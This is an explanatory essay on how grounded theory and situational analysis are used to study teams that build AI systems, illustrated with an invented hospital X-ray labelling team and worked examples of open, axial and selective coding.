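# Grounded theory and situational analysis in the study of how organisations build AI systems

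## What are grounded theory and situational analysis, and why use them on AI teams?

Grounded theory is a method of qualitative research, which relies more on words and observation than on counting. The researcher gathers interviews, field notes and documents, gives short labels to what happens in each passage, and compares the labels to develop concepts and an explanation, rather than starting with a hypothesis to test. The American sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss set out the method in 1967. Adele Clarke, one of Strauss's students, extended it into situational analysis, the subject of her 2005 book. In situational analysis, the researcher studies a whole situation and maps the people, things and ways of talking that make it up. Both methods came out of medical sociology. Social scientists now use them, and looser variants of them, to study the teams that build AI systems.

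Researchers study the teams because a trained model shows little about the decisions behind it. The model is a large file of numbers, which training adjusts until the model's outputs match the examples its makers supplied. The file doesn't show why the makers picked this task over another, why they used these examples, or who decided what counts as a right answer. A technical report can list the datasets and test scores and still leave out the options the team rejected. In *Whose Ground Truth?*, Denton, Díaz and colleagues (2021), writing from inside Google and its sister unit Jigsaw, complained that the ethics of the decisions behind machine learning datasets had received far too little attention.

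### The decisions before training

A decision before training is a design choice that a team makes before it trains a given model. "Before training" doesn't mean "pretraining", which is the first training stage of a language model and has its own prior decisions, such as which web pages to include. Six of these decisions before training matter most here. The examples in the table come from an invented hospital team that wants a model to read chest X-rays.

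| Decision | What the team settles | Example (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | What the model is for | Put the most urgent X-rays at the top of the radiologist's list |
| Target variable | The measurable thing the model will predict | Whether the image shows pneumonia |
| Data source | Where the examples come from | Five years of images from the hospital's own archive |
| Ground truth schema | The set of labels and measures that annotators apply to the data | "Pneumonia", "no pneumonia", "cannot tell" |
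| Annotation rules | Who does the labelling, and what they do when in doubt | Two radiologists label each image and a third settles disagreements |
| Benchmark | The test data and the score by which the team judges the model | The share of pneumonia cases the model finds in 1,000 images kept out of training |

Annotators are the people who attach the labels, and "ground truth" is the usual name for the labels that a team treats as correct.

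Each choice leaves several options for the next. The target variable in the example misses some urgent cases, because a patient with a collapsed lung needs urgent care but may not have pneumonia. If the invented team had chosen to predict which patients would need intensive care within two days, the same images would have had different labels, and training would have produced a different model. Both models could do well on their own benchmarks. To learn why the hospital ended up with one rather than the other, a researcher would need to have been present when the team decided, ask the people who were, or find the minutes.

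Real teams have reasons of this sort, which are often not technical and can't be seen in a dataset's finished labels. In 2023, Hubert Zając and colleagues studied how people create medical datasets for AI. *Position* (2026), which argues that people construct every ground truth, reports that they found outside influences on the ground truth schema, namely regulation, the expected use, and commercial and operational demands. Differences in expert knowledge and the limits of the labelling process also shaped the schema from within.

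### Watching, asking and making sense of the notes

Ethnographers study people by spending time with them at work, watching, asking questions and taking notes. In *Pixels and Weights*, a doctoral dissertation at Lund University, Engdahl (2025) used this method to study laboratories that do computer vision, the field that trains computers to interpret images. Engdahl argues for studying laboratories because researchers there construct the capabilities that everyone else then argues about. One of the dissertation's three studies follows the making of a benchmark dataset. Over a long collaboration, the researchers had to set a standard for the daily activities that the dataset would cover, then standards for turning the activities into data, for annotation and for the benchmark itself. These steps cover most of the table above.

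Interviews can reveal some of what researchers would learn from months of observation in a laboratory. The interview study *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026) looked for moments when AI practitioners justified their problem definitions, categories and proxies (measurable stand-ins for things that are hard to measure). A tick-box questionnaire would have worked poorly for this because its writer would have needed to know the likely justifications beforehand.

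Both approaches produce a lot of material that is hard to analyse. *Engaging Complexities* (Clarke and Keller, 2014), an interview about Clarke's career, gives a small example from an early job in survey research. Clarke, who had done the interviews, "was haunted" that the answers to open-ended questions stayed in the filing cabinets because no one knew what to do with them.

Grounded theory is a method for building a theory from interviews, documents and other qualitative data. Researchers begin by coding, which here means labelling passages of text, not programming. In the version most textbooks teach, open coding gives the first short labels, axial coding relates the labels to one another around a category, and selective coding organises the categories around a central one. Along the way, the researcher writes memos, which are notes that work out what a code or category means. Analysis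 starts with the first interview so that early findings can guide whom to see next. If early interviews in the invented hospital suggest that the choice of data labels depended on money, the researcher looks for whoever holds the budget. This is called theoretical sampling, which means choosing the next person, site or document by what the emerging theory still lacks. Researchers stop when new data add nothing to a category, a point they call saturation.

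### From the hospital ward to four versions

Glaser and Strauss developed grounded theory while studying how hospitals dealt with dying patients. They published *Awareness of Dying* in 1965 and *The Discovery of Grounded Theory*, their book on the method, in 1967. The hospital research included the concept of an "awareness context", meaning who knows what about the patient's condition and who knows that the others know. Sixty years later, Engdahl applies this concept to how laboratory researchers together make sense of models whose workings they cannot read.

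*Discriminating among grounded theory approaches* describes one founder of grounded theory, Strauss, as an expert in the sociology of meaning and interaction, and the other, Glaser, as trained in quantitative research. They wanted to show that qualitative work could be rigorous, at a time when most of their discipline treated measurement as the model of good science. Their collaboration did not last. In 1990 Strauss and Juliet Corbin published a textbook, *Basics of Qualitative Research*, that set out a detailed procedure for coding, and Glaser attacked it in a 1992 book.

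Kathy Charmaz, who had studied with both men, also disliked the textbook. In the interview *A Personal Journey with Grounded Theory Methodology* (Charmaz and Keller, 2016), Charmaz calls it "much too procedural, much too rigid" and doubts that it reflected Strauss's own position. By then outsiders were also criticising grounded theory. Researchers who study life stories said that coding chopped those stories into fragments, and some people wanted to drop the method altogether. Charmaz kept the tools (coding, memos, theoretical sampling) but changed the account of what they produce. In constructivist grounded theory, which Charmaz presented in a 2000 chapter and a 2006 book, the researcher and the people under study construct the data together, and the theory is also the researcher's construction. Charmaz traces the idea to a course taken in 1966, from which Charmaz concluded that much of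 what scientists call objectivity is agreement among scientists.

In *Constructivist Grounded Theory?*, Glaser (2002) objected that joint construction might describe long, in-depth interviews, but that these make up a small part of what grounded theorists do. The dispute affects how to read a study of an AI team. On Glaser's realist assumptions, two careful researchers studying the same team should arrive at much the same account of what is going on. On Charmaz's assumptions, a former engineer and a former nurse may well produce different theories, and each should explain how their own position affected the result.

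Clarke began a doctorate at the University of California, San Francisco, in 1980, learned grounded theory in Strauss's working group, and took over Strauss's former post in 1989. Her 2003 article on situational analysis led to the 2005 book *Situational Analysis: Grounded Theory After the Postmodern Turn*. The second edition, published in 2018 with Carrie Friese and Rachel Washburn as co-authors, replaced "postmodern" in the title with "interpretive". Reference lists such as the one in *How to do a grounded theory study* therefore give four main types of grounded theory: Glaser's, Strauss and Corbin's, Charmaz's and Clarke's. The sociologist Norman Denzin labelled them objectivist, systematic, constructivist and situationist, and Clarke thought the labels worked well.

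### Acting on a definition of the situation

Strauss belonged to symbolic interactionism, a school of American sociology which holds that people act on what things mean to them and work out those meanings by interacting with one another. The classic statement of this idea, which is older than the school's name, comes from William and Dorothy Thomas, who wrote in 1928 that "if men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences" (quoted in Bibbert 2025, *Assembling the Situation*). The philosopher George Herbert Mead supplied much of the theory. According to Mathar (2008), in *Making a Mess with Situational Analysis?*, Mead's student Herbert Blumer was the first to define the situation explicitly, as the moment in which people produce shared meanings through interaction.

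Labelling data is an unusually literal case of this. If the invented hospital team defines the radiologists' verdict as the truth, training will push the model to repeat it, and the team will count every departure from it as a model error. Both happen even when the radiologists are wrong about an image.

Grounded theorists who follow Strauss look for the main kinds of action in a setting. In the interview with Keller, Clarke uses the example of a student studying homecoming, the American custom of returning to one's old school for a reunion. The actions there might include remembering, meeting old friends, re-evaluating one's old self and preparing a wardrobe. Clarke's example for situational analysis is stray dogs in San Francisco. A narrow study would follow the city's dogcatcher around one neighbourhood. Clarke would also want to include the health department, the animal charity and its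 volunteers, the police, the city, state and federal bodies that run the parks, the money, and the history of people catching animals to sell to scientists. Most of this would never reach the final report, but the researcher would have considered it.

Keller asked where a situation starts and where it ends. Clarke replied that this is an empirical question, and that researchers set the boundary when they frame the project and may move it later. Keller later worried that the situation "could be the whole world". Clarke answered that, in the example of stray animals, a little of their long history plus the last two or three decades might be more than enough. This leaves much to judgement. With an AI team, it is not obvious whether the situation includes the scanner's manufacturer, the regulator, or the people who labelled a public dataset ten years earlier.

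Clarke's situational analysis is unrelated to two other approaches with the same name. In business, "situational analysis" or "situation analysis" means a set of techniques managers use to assess a firm's position before choosing a strategy. The philosopher Karl Popper used the term for a way of explaining a single decision. The researcher describes the problem the person faced, works out what would have been appropriate, and, assuming that people act appropriately, concludes that the person acted for that reason. Clarke doesn't assume that people act rationally, so the researcher also has to find out how the people in the situation understood their problem.

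### What Clarke thought was missing

Clarke first objected to grounded theory's search for one "basic social process" at the centre of everything. Glaser had advised in 1978 that a researcher who finds two core categories can pick one and demote the other. Clarke, in a passage that Bibbert quotes, asked "Basic for whom?" and why there should be only one. The worry is that a single process can hide differences between people. Suppose the analyst of the invented hospital decides that the labelling meetings are about reaching agreement. The analyst would then treat the radiologist's view that the whole schema is mistaken as a variation on agreement, and the findings would leave out the objection.

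According to Mathar, Clarke also found too little reflection on power in the philosophy behind grounded theory, and turned to the French thinker Michel Foucault to remedy this. This led Clarke to ask who has the authority to make which claims to knowledge about whom. In a hospital, for example, a researcher might ask whether a junior radiologist can overrule a senior one on a label, or whether a product manager can overrule both.

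Situational analysis also draws on Foucault's idea of discourse, meaning ways of talking and shared ideas that circulate well beyond any one speaker and shape what people do. Clarke told Keller that interactionists had mostly focused on the individual who speaks. A company's slogan about patients has no single speaker, yet it can determine which problem a team thinks is worth solving. Situational analysts would put the slogan on the map as a discursive element. They would also map things such as the scanner, the image format, and the labelling software that allows only one label per image. According to *Situational Analysis in Practice*, by Clarke, Washburn and Friese, grounded theorists focus on human action, while situational analysts focus on all the elements of a situation, human and nonhuman, and the relations among them.

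Clarke uses the term "implicated actors" for people whom a group talks about or addresses, and whom its actions may greatly affect, but who are absent from the group or lack a full say in it. Others speak for them, often "for their own good". Clarke's prime example is social policy, which policymakers rarely draw up with the people it affects. Patients whose X-rays an AI team labels are in much the same position. An ethnographer who takes notes only on the team's meetings will record a lot of what others say about patients but nothing that patients say themselves.

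How much of this was new is debatable. Clarke granted, in passages that Mathar reports, that the older pragmatists had always paid attention to objects, though without making a method of it, and that interactionists had long tried to see the world from the underdog's side. Strauss and Corbin had also designed a diagram, the conditional matrix, to include surrounding conditions such as community and nation. Clarke thought it a step in the right direction but too rigid, and wrong to put the conditions outside the situation: "The conditions of the situation are in the situation." On this view, a hospital's budget is part of the situation, and the researcher has to show where it affects the labelling. A good grounded theorist could presumably have noticed the budget, the software and the silent patient without Clarke's help, so the fairest criticism of the older procedure seems to be that it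 didn't require anyone to look for them.

Vivian Martin, a grounded theorist of Glaser's school, rejected the charge about basic social processes in 2006 and added that changes as large as Clarke's pretty much made a new method. Whisker (2018) reviewed the second edition and thought it supported Martin's point about a new method. Clarke, Friese and Washburn now call situational analysis distinct from grounded theory. A researcher may use it alone or add a constructivist grounded theory study of the same team to analyse what its members do. Clarke and her colleagues advise doing the two analyses one at a time and not blending them.

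## How does an ethnographer get into an AI team and record what it decides?

Ethnographers who set out to study an algorithm often can't find one. Schinkel (2023), in *Steps to an Ecology of Algorithms*, a review of social scientists' work on the subject, notes that even software developers often can't point to a single object, and that companies use the law to keep their systems secret. The work that goes into a model is easier to observe. Lee (2025), in *The practices and politics of machine learning*, recommends looking at four points where technical work turns into political choice: feature extraction (developers deciding which aspects of the world the model will use to make predictions), vectorization (turning people and things into lists of numbers), clustering (sorting them into groups) and data drift (changes over time that leave old data out of step with the world).

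At any of these points, people talk in meetings, send messages, edit files and make slides, and an ethnographer can treat all of it as data. One kind of data is rarely enough to reconstruct a decision. Suppose the invented hospital team drops "cannot tell" from its list of labels, so that radiologists have to choose between "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". The table shows what a researcher might learn from each kind of material.

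| Material | What a researcher could learn | What the researcher would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Field notes from the meeting | Who proposed the change, who objected and how the argument ended | Anything people settled beforehand, or said in terms the researcher didn't know |
| Interviews | Members' reasons, including ones nobody gave in the meeting | Reasons they have forgotten or would rather not give |
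| Chat channel | Complaints and half-made decisions, with dates | Phone calls and private messages |
| Code repository (the archive of every version of the code) | The day the label disappeared, and who removed it | Why, unless the programmer left a comment |
| Annotation guidelines | The new rule, and the old one if earlier drafts survive | Whether the radiologists follow it |
| Slides | How the team justified the change to its managers | Options the team dropped before it made the slides |

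Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, collected most of these. They studied three developers at a private American university who were building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. Szymanski joined the team for twelve weeks in the summer of 2025, went to its daily progress meetings, and could read its Slack channels, email threads and shared documents. She took notes during meetings and wrote them up the same day under fixed headings, including "Decision Points", "Rationales" and "Tensions/Trade-offs". The headings help in studying decisions because a note-taker with nothing to write under "Rationales" will notice that nobody gave a reason.

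The notes, interviews and documents let the researchers identify options the team had abandoned. The developers first wanted to record real consultations between lecturers and teaching experts, but dropped the plan because recording might have changed the conversations and put lecturers off. They then staged a few consultations, found the transcripts too few and too messy, and built a chatbot that played the lecturer while experts typed replies. Someone who had only the final training data, 1,000 synthetic dialogues, could not have known about the plan to record real consultations.

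Szymanski observed the team for 70.8 hours, or just under six hours a week. The team's regular meetings took more than four hours a week, so she probably saw a lot of discussion but little of what the developers did alone at their screens.

### Engdahl's four years in computer vision

Engdahl started without a team to join. He was a doctoral student on a project funded by the European Research Council. The project was about how groups such as archaeologists and forensic scientists use three-dimensional reconstruction, which builds digital models of objects and places from photographs or laser scans. His colleagues were studying the users, and he decided to study the laboratories that develop the techniques. The project gave him money and an institutional standing that scientists could recognise.

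He searched LinkedIn for people with job titles such as "Computer Vision Scientist", subscribed to newsletters, and went to conferences and networking events, where he could recruit in person. At first he followed everything "neural" in computer vision, but this soon became unmanageable. Later he looked for people who did particular kinds of work, such as building models or preparing data. This is close to theoretical sampling, though he describes it only as a more targeted procedure. He usually asked for an interview first, then asked whether he could visit the workplace or sit in on a meeting.

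Between January 2022 and October 2024, Engdahl conducted 36 interviews with 31 people. According to the methods chapter of the dissertation, about eight lasted half an hour and most took between one and two hours, but the appendix lists fifteen half-hour interviews and only about a dozen that reached an hour. Half an hour leaves little time to open files and go through how someone made a choice, though Engdahl resists the conclusion that the longer interviews produced more.

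His longest stay in one place was a month, in October 2024, at a leading academic AI laboratory in the United States that specialises in three-dimensional vision. He attended project meetings, mostly without speaking, and saved his questions for interviews. He interviewed fourteen doctoral students on site, one of them three times. Where he could, he also kept code snippets, screenshots and whiteboard sketches. He followed the laboratory's papers and talks online before he arrived and afterwards. A month seems long enough to learn how researchers discuss their models, but it is short for studying decisions made before training, since many of the students had presumably chosen their problems and datasets before he got there.

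Engdahl came across the project for his dataset study in a newsletter. A large technology company and universities in several countries had collected first-person video of everyday activities, and he followed the consortium for 14 months, largely online and with little need to travel. The online material included a discussion forum on the project's website, recorded workshops and the guidelines for annotators. The project's page on GitHub, a service that hosts code repositories, held code updates, work logs and error reports. He announced himself in the forum, wrote to key contributors and signed the licence agreement that protected the data. Signing gave him the files and brought him closer to the dataset's creators. The published article draws on 15 interviews and the online material.

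Online records have an advantage over memory because they are dated and weren't written for the ethnographer. Engdahl reasoned that anything written down must have mattered to someone at the time. But the consortium had announced its dataset in 2021, before he found it, so for the earliest choices, such as which everyday activities to include, he had to rely on documents and members' memories. He also couldn't get individual consent from everyone whose work he was reading, so he asked the people he interviewed, informed the rest through the project's shared email address, and altered online quotations to make them harder to trace.

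Older laboratory studies often stayed with one group, but Engdahl gives several reasons for moving between sites. Comparing laboratories helped him see what was peculiar to each, and contacts at one site led to others. He also thought AI was spreading through too many institutions at once for a single organisation to be the natural unit of study. Besides the laboratory and the consortium, he studied three groups that were adapting existing models to analyse birds, detect cars and support radiation therapy. The drawback was that he kept encountering projects and vocabulary he didn't know. He quotes a warning from other ethnographers about the "fine line between site hopping and site staying", and reports in detail on only a few of the places he visited.

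### Gatekeepers, secrecy and arriving late

Most software firms are harder to enter than a public forum. *Teaching and Learning Ethnography for Software Engineering Contexts* (2024), a guide for researchers, advises finding a gatekeeper, an insider who negotiates with the team before the researcher arrives and arranges access to documents and tools. The firm and the researcher then sign agreements on nondisclosure and who owns any resulting intellectual property. The gatekeeper presumably affects what the researcher sees, since a manager is likely to suggest a team that is doing well. For the bird study, Engdahl used what he calls a door opener, a scientist with posts at a university group and a national AI centre, who introduced him to a loose network of people rather than to one organisation.

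Secrecy also limits interview studies. *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024) looked at how practitioners measure harmful portrayals of social groups by systems built on language models. Many people in relevant jobs declined to take part, citing nondisclosure agreements or other worries about confidentiality. Twelve agreed, and some of them declined to answer particular questions. The people who decline interviews may well be those with the most sensitive decisions to describe.

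Researchers also remove detail before publication. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* studies a small, specialised field, so according to its ethics statement it describes employers, job titles, named technologies and locations only in general terms. This protects the interviewees, but it also prevents readers from connecting a decision to a product or checking an interviewee's account against the company's public documents.

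A researcher who already works at the company can avoid much of the trouble over access. In *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), the first author was the AI governance officer at the company studied and ran a workshop for eight colleagues during working hours. Participants knew about this double role and knew that refusing to take part in the research would not affect their performance reviews. The company checked the manuscript for commercially sensitive information but did not edit the findings. Even with these precautions, a developer may be wary of describing a shortcut to the colleague responsible for AI governance.

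Technical language is a problem even after the researcher gets in. In one discussion at Engdahl's laboratory, a scientist asked whether the group could use reinforcement learning, a way of training a model by rewarding it, and another doubted that they had the right "action space", the set of moves open to the model. An observer who didn't know these terms could easily have missed that the two were weighing a design choice. Engdahl took courses in machine learning and in the programming language Python, and familiarised himself with the textbooks on the laboratory's desks. When a phrase confused him, he wrote it down and looked into it if it came up again elsewhere.

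Timing is harder to fix. The chatbot team had already interviewed teaching consultants and sketched possible features at a workshop before Szymanski arrived. Of the decisions made before training, the choice of problem comes first and seems to be the one ethnographers are most likely to miss, because an outsider often has nothing to ask to join until a team has a project.

### What people say and what they do

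A researcher who arrives late usually has to rely on interviews to learn what happened earlier. Engdahl treats what people tell him as their definition of the situation, which may have changed since the events, and assumes that it has some meaningful relation to what they did. This is a milder view of what he calls "the infamous gap between talking and doing" than that of a strict sceptic, who would say that an interview is evidence only of how people talk in interviews.

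People may describe their work inaccurately without lying. In the invented hospital, a radiologist might sincerely say that the label depends on the image alone, yet glance at the patient's blood results before choosing it. A researcher in the room would see the glance but would still have to ask the radiologist the reason for it.

Engdahl's main remedy was to ask participants to show him the digital objects they were talking about. He also sat with one participant at work, who sometimes gave a running commentary and sometimes went quiet, then summed up what had happened on the screen. He could check some accounts against project documents and work logs. Szymanski and her colleagues held short, informal interviews right after an event, such as a change to the scoring criteria, so that people had less time to tidy up their reasons. They based their questions for the longer final interviews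 on the field notes, so they could ask about things Szymanski had seen.

These methods narrow the gap but don't close it, because the participant chooses which screen to show and a running commentary is still talk. The ethnographer's presence can also change what there is to record. Szymanski and colleagues say that the team's awareness of her double role encouraged reflective discussion. This helps if the aim is to collect reasons, but the developers may have explained themselves more than they would have without her.

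### Inside the companies that train the largest models

As of December 2026, no outside ethnographer seems to have published a field study from inside one of the companies that train the largest models. The nearest thing is an interview study by Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies at the time and four had left such companies. The questions were about whether AI would automate AI research, what the risks were and what governments should do. The answers are useful as evidence of opinion, but they contain little about how a team picked its data. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to keep more of their most capable research systems for internal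 use, which would leave outsiders with even less to study.

AI companies give some outsiders access, at least those whose results they want. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments. It has also tested the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their own AI agents (models that carry out tasks with some independence). But METR's evaluators go in to assess risk, not to find out why staff chose one dataset over another.

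Much of what the public knows about daily work in these companies comes from the companies themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI published a post on how far it had automated its research. Fortune (2026) called the picture "unusually granular" and reported that the median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on computing for AI agents. The post was published under the company's name, with no individual author listed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses previously unreleased internal data to describe how the company hands over development work to its models.

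*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, gathers what AI companies have disclosed about their use of AI in research and development. Claude, Anthropic's model, writes more than 90% of the code added to the company's codebase. By Anthropic's own measure, the share of research and development work that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. People still set the overall direction, but in one Anthropic project that was their only meaningful contribution, and the agents designed every experiment. Pistillo and colleagues complain that companies publish these figures voluntarily, sporadically and each by its own metrics. The percentages also don't show an ethnographer how a person and an agent chose an experiment, or which alternatives they dropped.

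There also seems to be no published ethnography of a team in which agents do much of the design work. The chatbot team comes closest, because it had one language model play the lecturer and another grade the results, but the developers made the decisions themselves. An ethnographer at Anthropic would have plenty of written material, since the agents' sessions leave transcripts. In August 2026 about 30,000 agents were working there at any one time. The company's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week as possibly harmful, and staff read about 50 of them.

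## How does coding turn field notes into an explanation?

An ethnographer studying a team soon has hundreds of pages of notes, which record what people did but don't explain it. *Grounded Theory Research* (Corbin and Strauss, 1990) describes how to develop a theory from such notes. Corbin and Strauss wanted a grounded theory to explain as well as describe, by stating the conditions under which people act in a certain way and what follows when they do. The field note below and the hospital team it describes are invented.

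> The labelling meeting starts on Tuesday at 4.10 p.m. Lena (data scientist) shows a slide. Dr Amin and Dr Holt labelled the same 200 X-rays and disagreed on 31. In 26 of those, one doctor had chosen "cannot tell". Holt says he picks it when he would order another scan. Amin picks it only when the image is blurred. Lena suggests writing a rule. Amin says, "We'd be arguing until Christmas." Marcus (project manager) says training starts on Friday, and the room goes silent. Lena says the model can't learn a shrug anyway. Marcus proposes dropping "cannot tell" and letting the third radiologist settle those images. Holt says, "Fine, but those patients don't go away." Lena deletes the label from the guidelines, and nobody writes down the reason.

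### Open coding

The researcher starts by giving each passage a short label.

| Passage in the field note (invented) | Open code |
|---|---|
| Lena's slide shows 31 disagreements | Counting disagreements |
| Holt and Amin explain when they pick "cannot tell" | Using one label in two ways |
| Lena suggests writing a rule | Proposing a rule |
| "We'd be arguing until Christmas" | Expecting endless argument |
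| Marcus says training starts on Friday | Invoking the deadline |
| The model "can't learn a shrug" | Treating doubt as useless to the model |
| Marcus proposes dropping the label and Lena deletes it | Dropping the label |
| The third radiologist will settle those images | Handing the doubt to someone else |
| "Those patients don't go away" | Warning that unclear cases remain |
| Nobody writes down the reason | Leaving no record |

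All ten codes name an action. Charmaz (2006), in *Constructing Grounded Theory*, recommends this, following Glaser, because nouns turn actions into topics. A code such as "deadline" would leave out who brought up the deadline and why. Charmaz first coded the story of an ill woman whose daughter had learned of the illness from somebody else as "receiving news indirectly", but changed the code to "receiving second-hand news" because the neutral wording lost the daughter's anger. A vivid code can also overstate what happened. "Invoking the deadline" implies that Marcus used the date to end the argument, when he may only have been reminding people of it.

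Beginners often write summaries instead of concepts, as Strauss noticed in 1987, according to Kelle's *"Emergence" vs. "Forcing" of Empirical Data?* (2005). "Lena wants a rule" is a summary, and it would be little use for comparing this meeting with one at another hospital. Other beginners produce too many codes. Kelle quotes junior researchers who tried to read their interviews with no prior ideas. They believed that "everything counts", so they coded every marginal incident, discussed each one at length and ended up with more material than they could handle.

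Researchers can also read their own feelings into the data when they code it. One of Charmaz's students, who had become paraplegic after a car hit his bicycle, interviewed ten people about adapting to disability. Their stories were full of courage and hope, but his analysis was about grief and anger. Charmaz thinks he might have noticed the mismatch before he handed in the paper if he had coded line by line.

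Charmaz thinks line-by-line coding works less well on field notes than on interviews, partly because the notes are already in the observer's words. In the invented note, "silence" is the ethnographer's word for a pause that may have lasted two seconds. A researcher who coded it as "giving in to the deadline" would be interpreting the ethnographer's interpretation. For notes like these, Charmaz prefers to compare whole incidents.

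### Comparing incidents and writing memos

Constant comparison means checking each new incident against earlier ones for similarities and differences, then checking it against the codes. Suppose the invented ethnographer has notes on two other incidents. In March, a month before an earlier training run, Holt and Amin disagreed about whether old scarring counted as pneumonia. They spent an hour reviewing images with Lena and wrote a rule. On another day, an engineer left 40 blurred X-rays out of the dataset because nobody could read them.

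At first the ethnographer might code both the blurred X-rays and Tuesday's decision as "removing doubt". Comparing them shows that when the team drops the label, a radiologist has to give a verdict on a patient whose image is unclear, whereas the patient disappears from the data when the engineer drops the image. The ethnographer therefore splits the code in two. Corbin and Strauss regard such splits as a gain in precision, and they also expect comparison to expose misplaced data. A researcher who compares only incidents that look alike will miss a lot. Charmaz suggests starting with similar events and moving on to dissimilar ones, especially when the events are so routine that nothing stands out.

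Comparison also helps the researcher group the codes. The ten from Tuesday's meeting might go together like this:

- **Disagreeing over a label:** counting disagreements; using one label in two ways.
- **Running out of time to argue:** proposing a rule; expecting endless argument; invoking the deadline.
- **Taking doubt out of the schema:** treating doubt as useless to the model; dropping the label; handing the doubt to someone else.
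- **Losing track of doubt:** warning that unclear cases remain; leaving no record.

Corbin and Strauss insist that a heading over a group of codes needs more work before it is a category. In their example, a patient with a chronic illness rests between shaving and bathing, which they code as "pacing". They group it with "self-medicating", "resting" and "watching one's diet" under the heading "Self Strategies for Controlling Illness". The researcher then has to find out when patients use these strategies, how much knowledge they need and what results. In the hospital, "taking doubt out of the schema" would need similar work. Its properties include how long the change lasts (from a trial week to permanently), who decides on it and whether anyone records it.

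The researcher works out such questions in memos, starting with the first coding session. An invented memo on Tuesday's meeting might read:

> **Taking doubt out of the schema.** At first I thought they dropped the label because of Friday's deadline. But Amin had rejected the idea of a rule before Marcus mentioned Friday. Did she already know the date, or does she think no rule would work? In March they had a month and wrote a rule for scarring. Was that because they had more time, or because scarring is easier to define? Lena's "shrug" suggests that the label was awkward for the model and the disagreement was a convenient reason to get rid of it. I should ask Lena whether she wanted it gone before Tuesday, and ask Amin what she would have done with another month.

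Corbin and Strauss warn that researchers who go straight from coding to writing lose much of the conceptual detail. Here they could easily lose the order of events, because a list of ten codes no longer shows that Amin spoke before Marcus. A researcher who forgot that order might write that the deadline caused the decision without ever asking anyone whether it did.

### Axial coding

In axial coding, the researcher takes one category and looks for whatever connects to it. *Axial Coding*, an entry in a coding manual, compares the category to the axis of a wooden wheel, with spokes extending from it. Strauss and Corbin proposed a scheme for finding these connections, called the coding paradigm, and revised it several times. Kelle lists four items in Strauss's 1987 version and six in the 1990 textbook, which separated causal conditions from context and from "intervening conditions". A later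 version, which Charmaz describes, has three parts: conditions (why, where and when something happens), actions and interactions (who does what and how), and consequences (what happens as a result).

| Part of the scheme | "Taking doubt out of the schema" (invented) |
|---|---|
| Conditions | The radiologists use "cannot tell" in different ways; no written rule exists; training starts in three days |
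| Actions and interactions | Amin rejects a rule; Lena calls the label useless to the model; Marcus proposes dropping it; Holt gives way with a warning; Lena deletes it |
| Consequences | The third radiologist has to choose "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" for unclear images; the model gets no examples that radiologists marked as doubtful; later staff can't find out why |

The ethnographer saw all the actions in the table, but none of the consequences had happened by the end of the meeting. The third radiologist might refuse to choose, or Lena might keep a private list of doubtful images. Corbin and Strauss allow a researcher to infer likely links from experience, as long as these remain provisional until further data repeatedly support them. The table is therefore provisional even when full, and the easiest mistake at this stage is to treat it as a finding.

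They also expect the researcher to look for conditions outside the room. Somebody set the Friday deadline, perhaps because the hospital had rented computing time for that weekend. It isn't enough to mention the rental as background. The researcher has to show how it affected what people did, for example by finding out whether Marcus could have moved the date and what it would have cost. (Clarke's maps handle the same case differently.)

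The table and the March incident lead to a proposition: *when radiologists disagree about what a label means, the team writes a rule if it has time, and drops the label if training is about to start.* This explanation is modest, but it goes beyond the field note because it also covers what the team would have done under other conditions. So far it rests on one incident of each kind.

### Selective coding

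Later in the study, the researcher looks for a core category that connects the others. Corbin and Strauss suggest asking what all the action seems to be about and how to summarise the findings in a few sentences. In the invented hospital, the answer might be "designing out disagreement", meaning the team changes the schema, the rules or the data so that radiologists have no chance to disagree. Disagreement and lack of time then become conditions; writing a rule, dropping a label and leaving out images become strategies; and losing track of doubt becomes a consequence.

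"Meeting the deadline" would connect most of the same material. Clarke, commenting on a draft of Corbin and Strauss's article, pointed out that researchers often have several schemes and must choose the one that "best captures the whole shebang", and asked how they were supposed to do that. Corbin and Strauss answered that enough coding usually makes the choice clear, but admitted that even experienced researchers sometimes have to compare the schemes against each other. In the example, "designing out disagreement" has an advantage because it also covers the rule about scarring, which the team wrote with a month to spare. The choice would be harder if most of the remaining notes were about dates.

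Counting can help a little. In *Managing Technical Debt in a Multidisciplinary Data Intensive Software Team*, Graetsch, Hoda and colleagues (2025) observed a 12-person data analytics team for six weeks. They had set out to study how specialists from different fields work together on data, but noticed during the fieldwork that the team kept returning to technical debt, the software engineers' term for extra work created later by shortcuts taken to deliver on time. More than 30% of the interactions they observed touched on it, and they wrote the paper's research questions around it. Corbin and Strauss accept counts made afterwards from systematic notes, but warn that an observer who is busy counting may miss something new. A high count also doesn't make a category central, since the hospital team may often discuss software updates even if that explains nothing about its labels.

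Selective coding also exposes weak categories. "Losing track of doubt" rests on one remark by Holt and on something nobody did. The ethnographer would have to go back to the notes or the hospital before building much on it.

### Choosing the next case and deciding when to stop

Theoretical sampling starts well before the core category is settled. In Corbin and Strauss's example of a study of nurses' work, the researcher samples incidents of work rather than nurses. To see what makes the work more or less intense, the researcher chooses places where it is likely to differ, such as an intensive care unit and home visits. In the hospital, finding a team in a different position would therefore be more useful than interviewing five more radiologists about Tuesday.

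The best next case is one that could overturn the proposition. Suppose a second invented team in the same hospital is labelling wrist X-rays for fractures. Its radiologists also disagree about "cannot tell", but model training is six months away. According to the proposition, they will write a rule. If they drop the label instead, a close deadline isn't necessary for that choice, and Lena's remark about what a model can learn starts to look like the better explanation.

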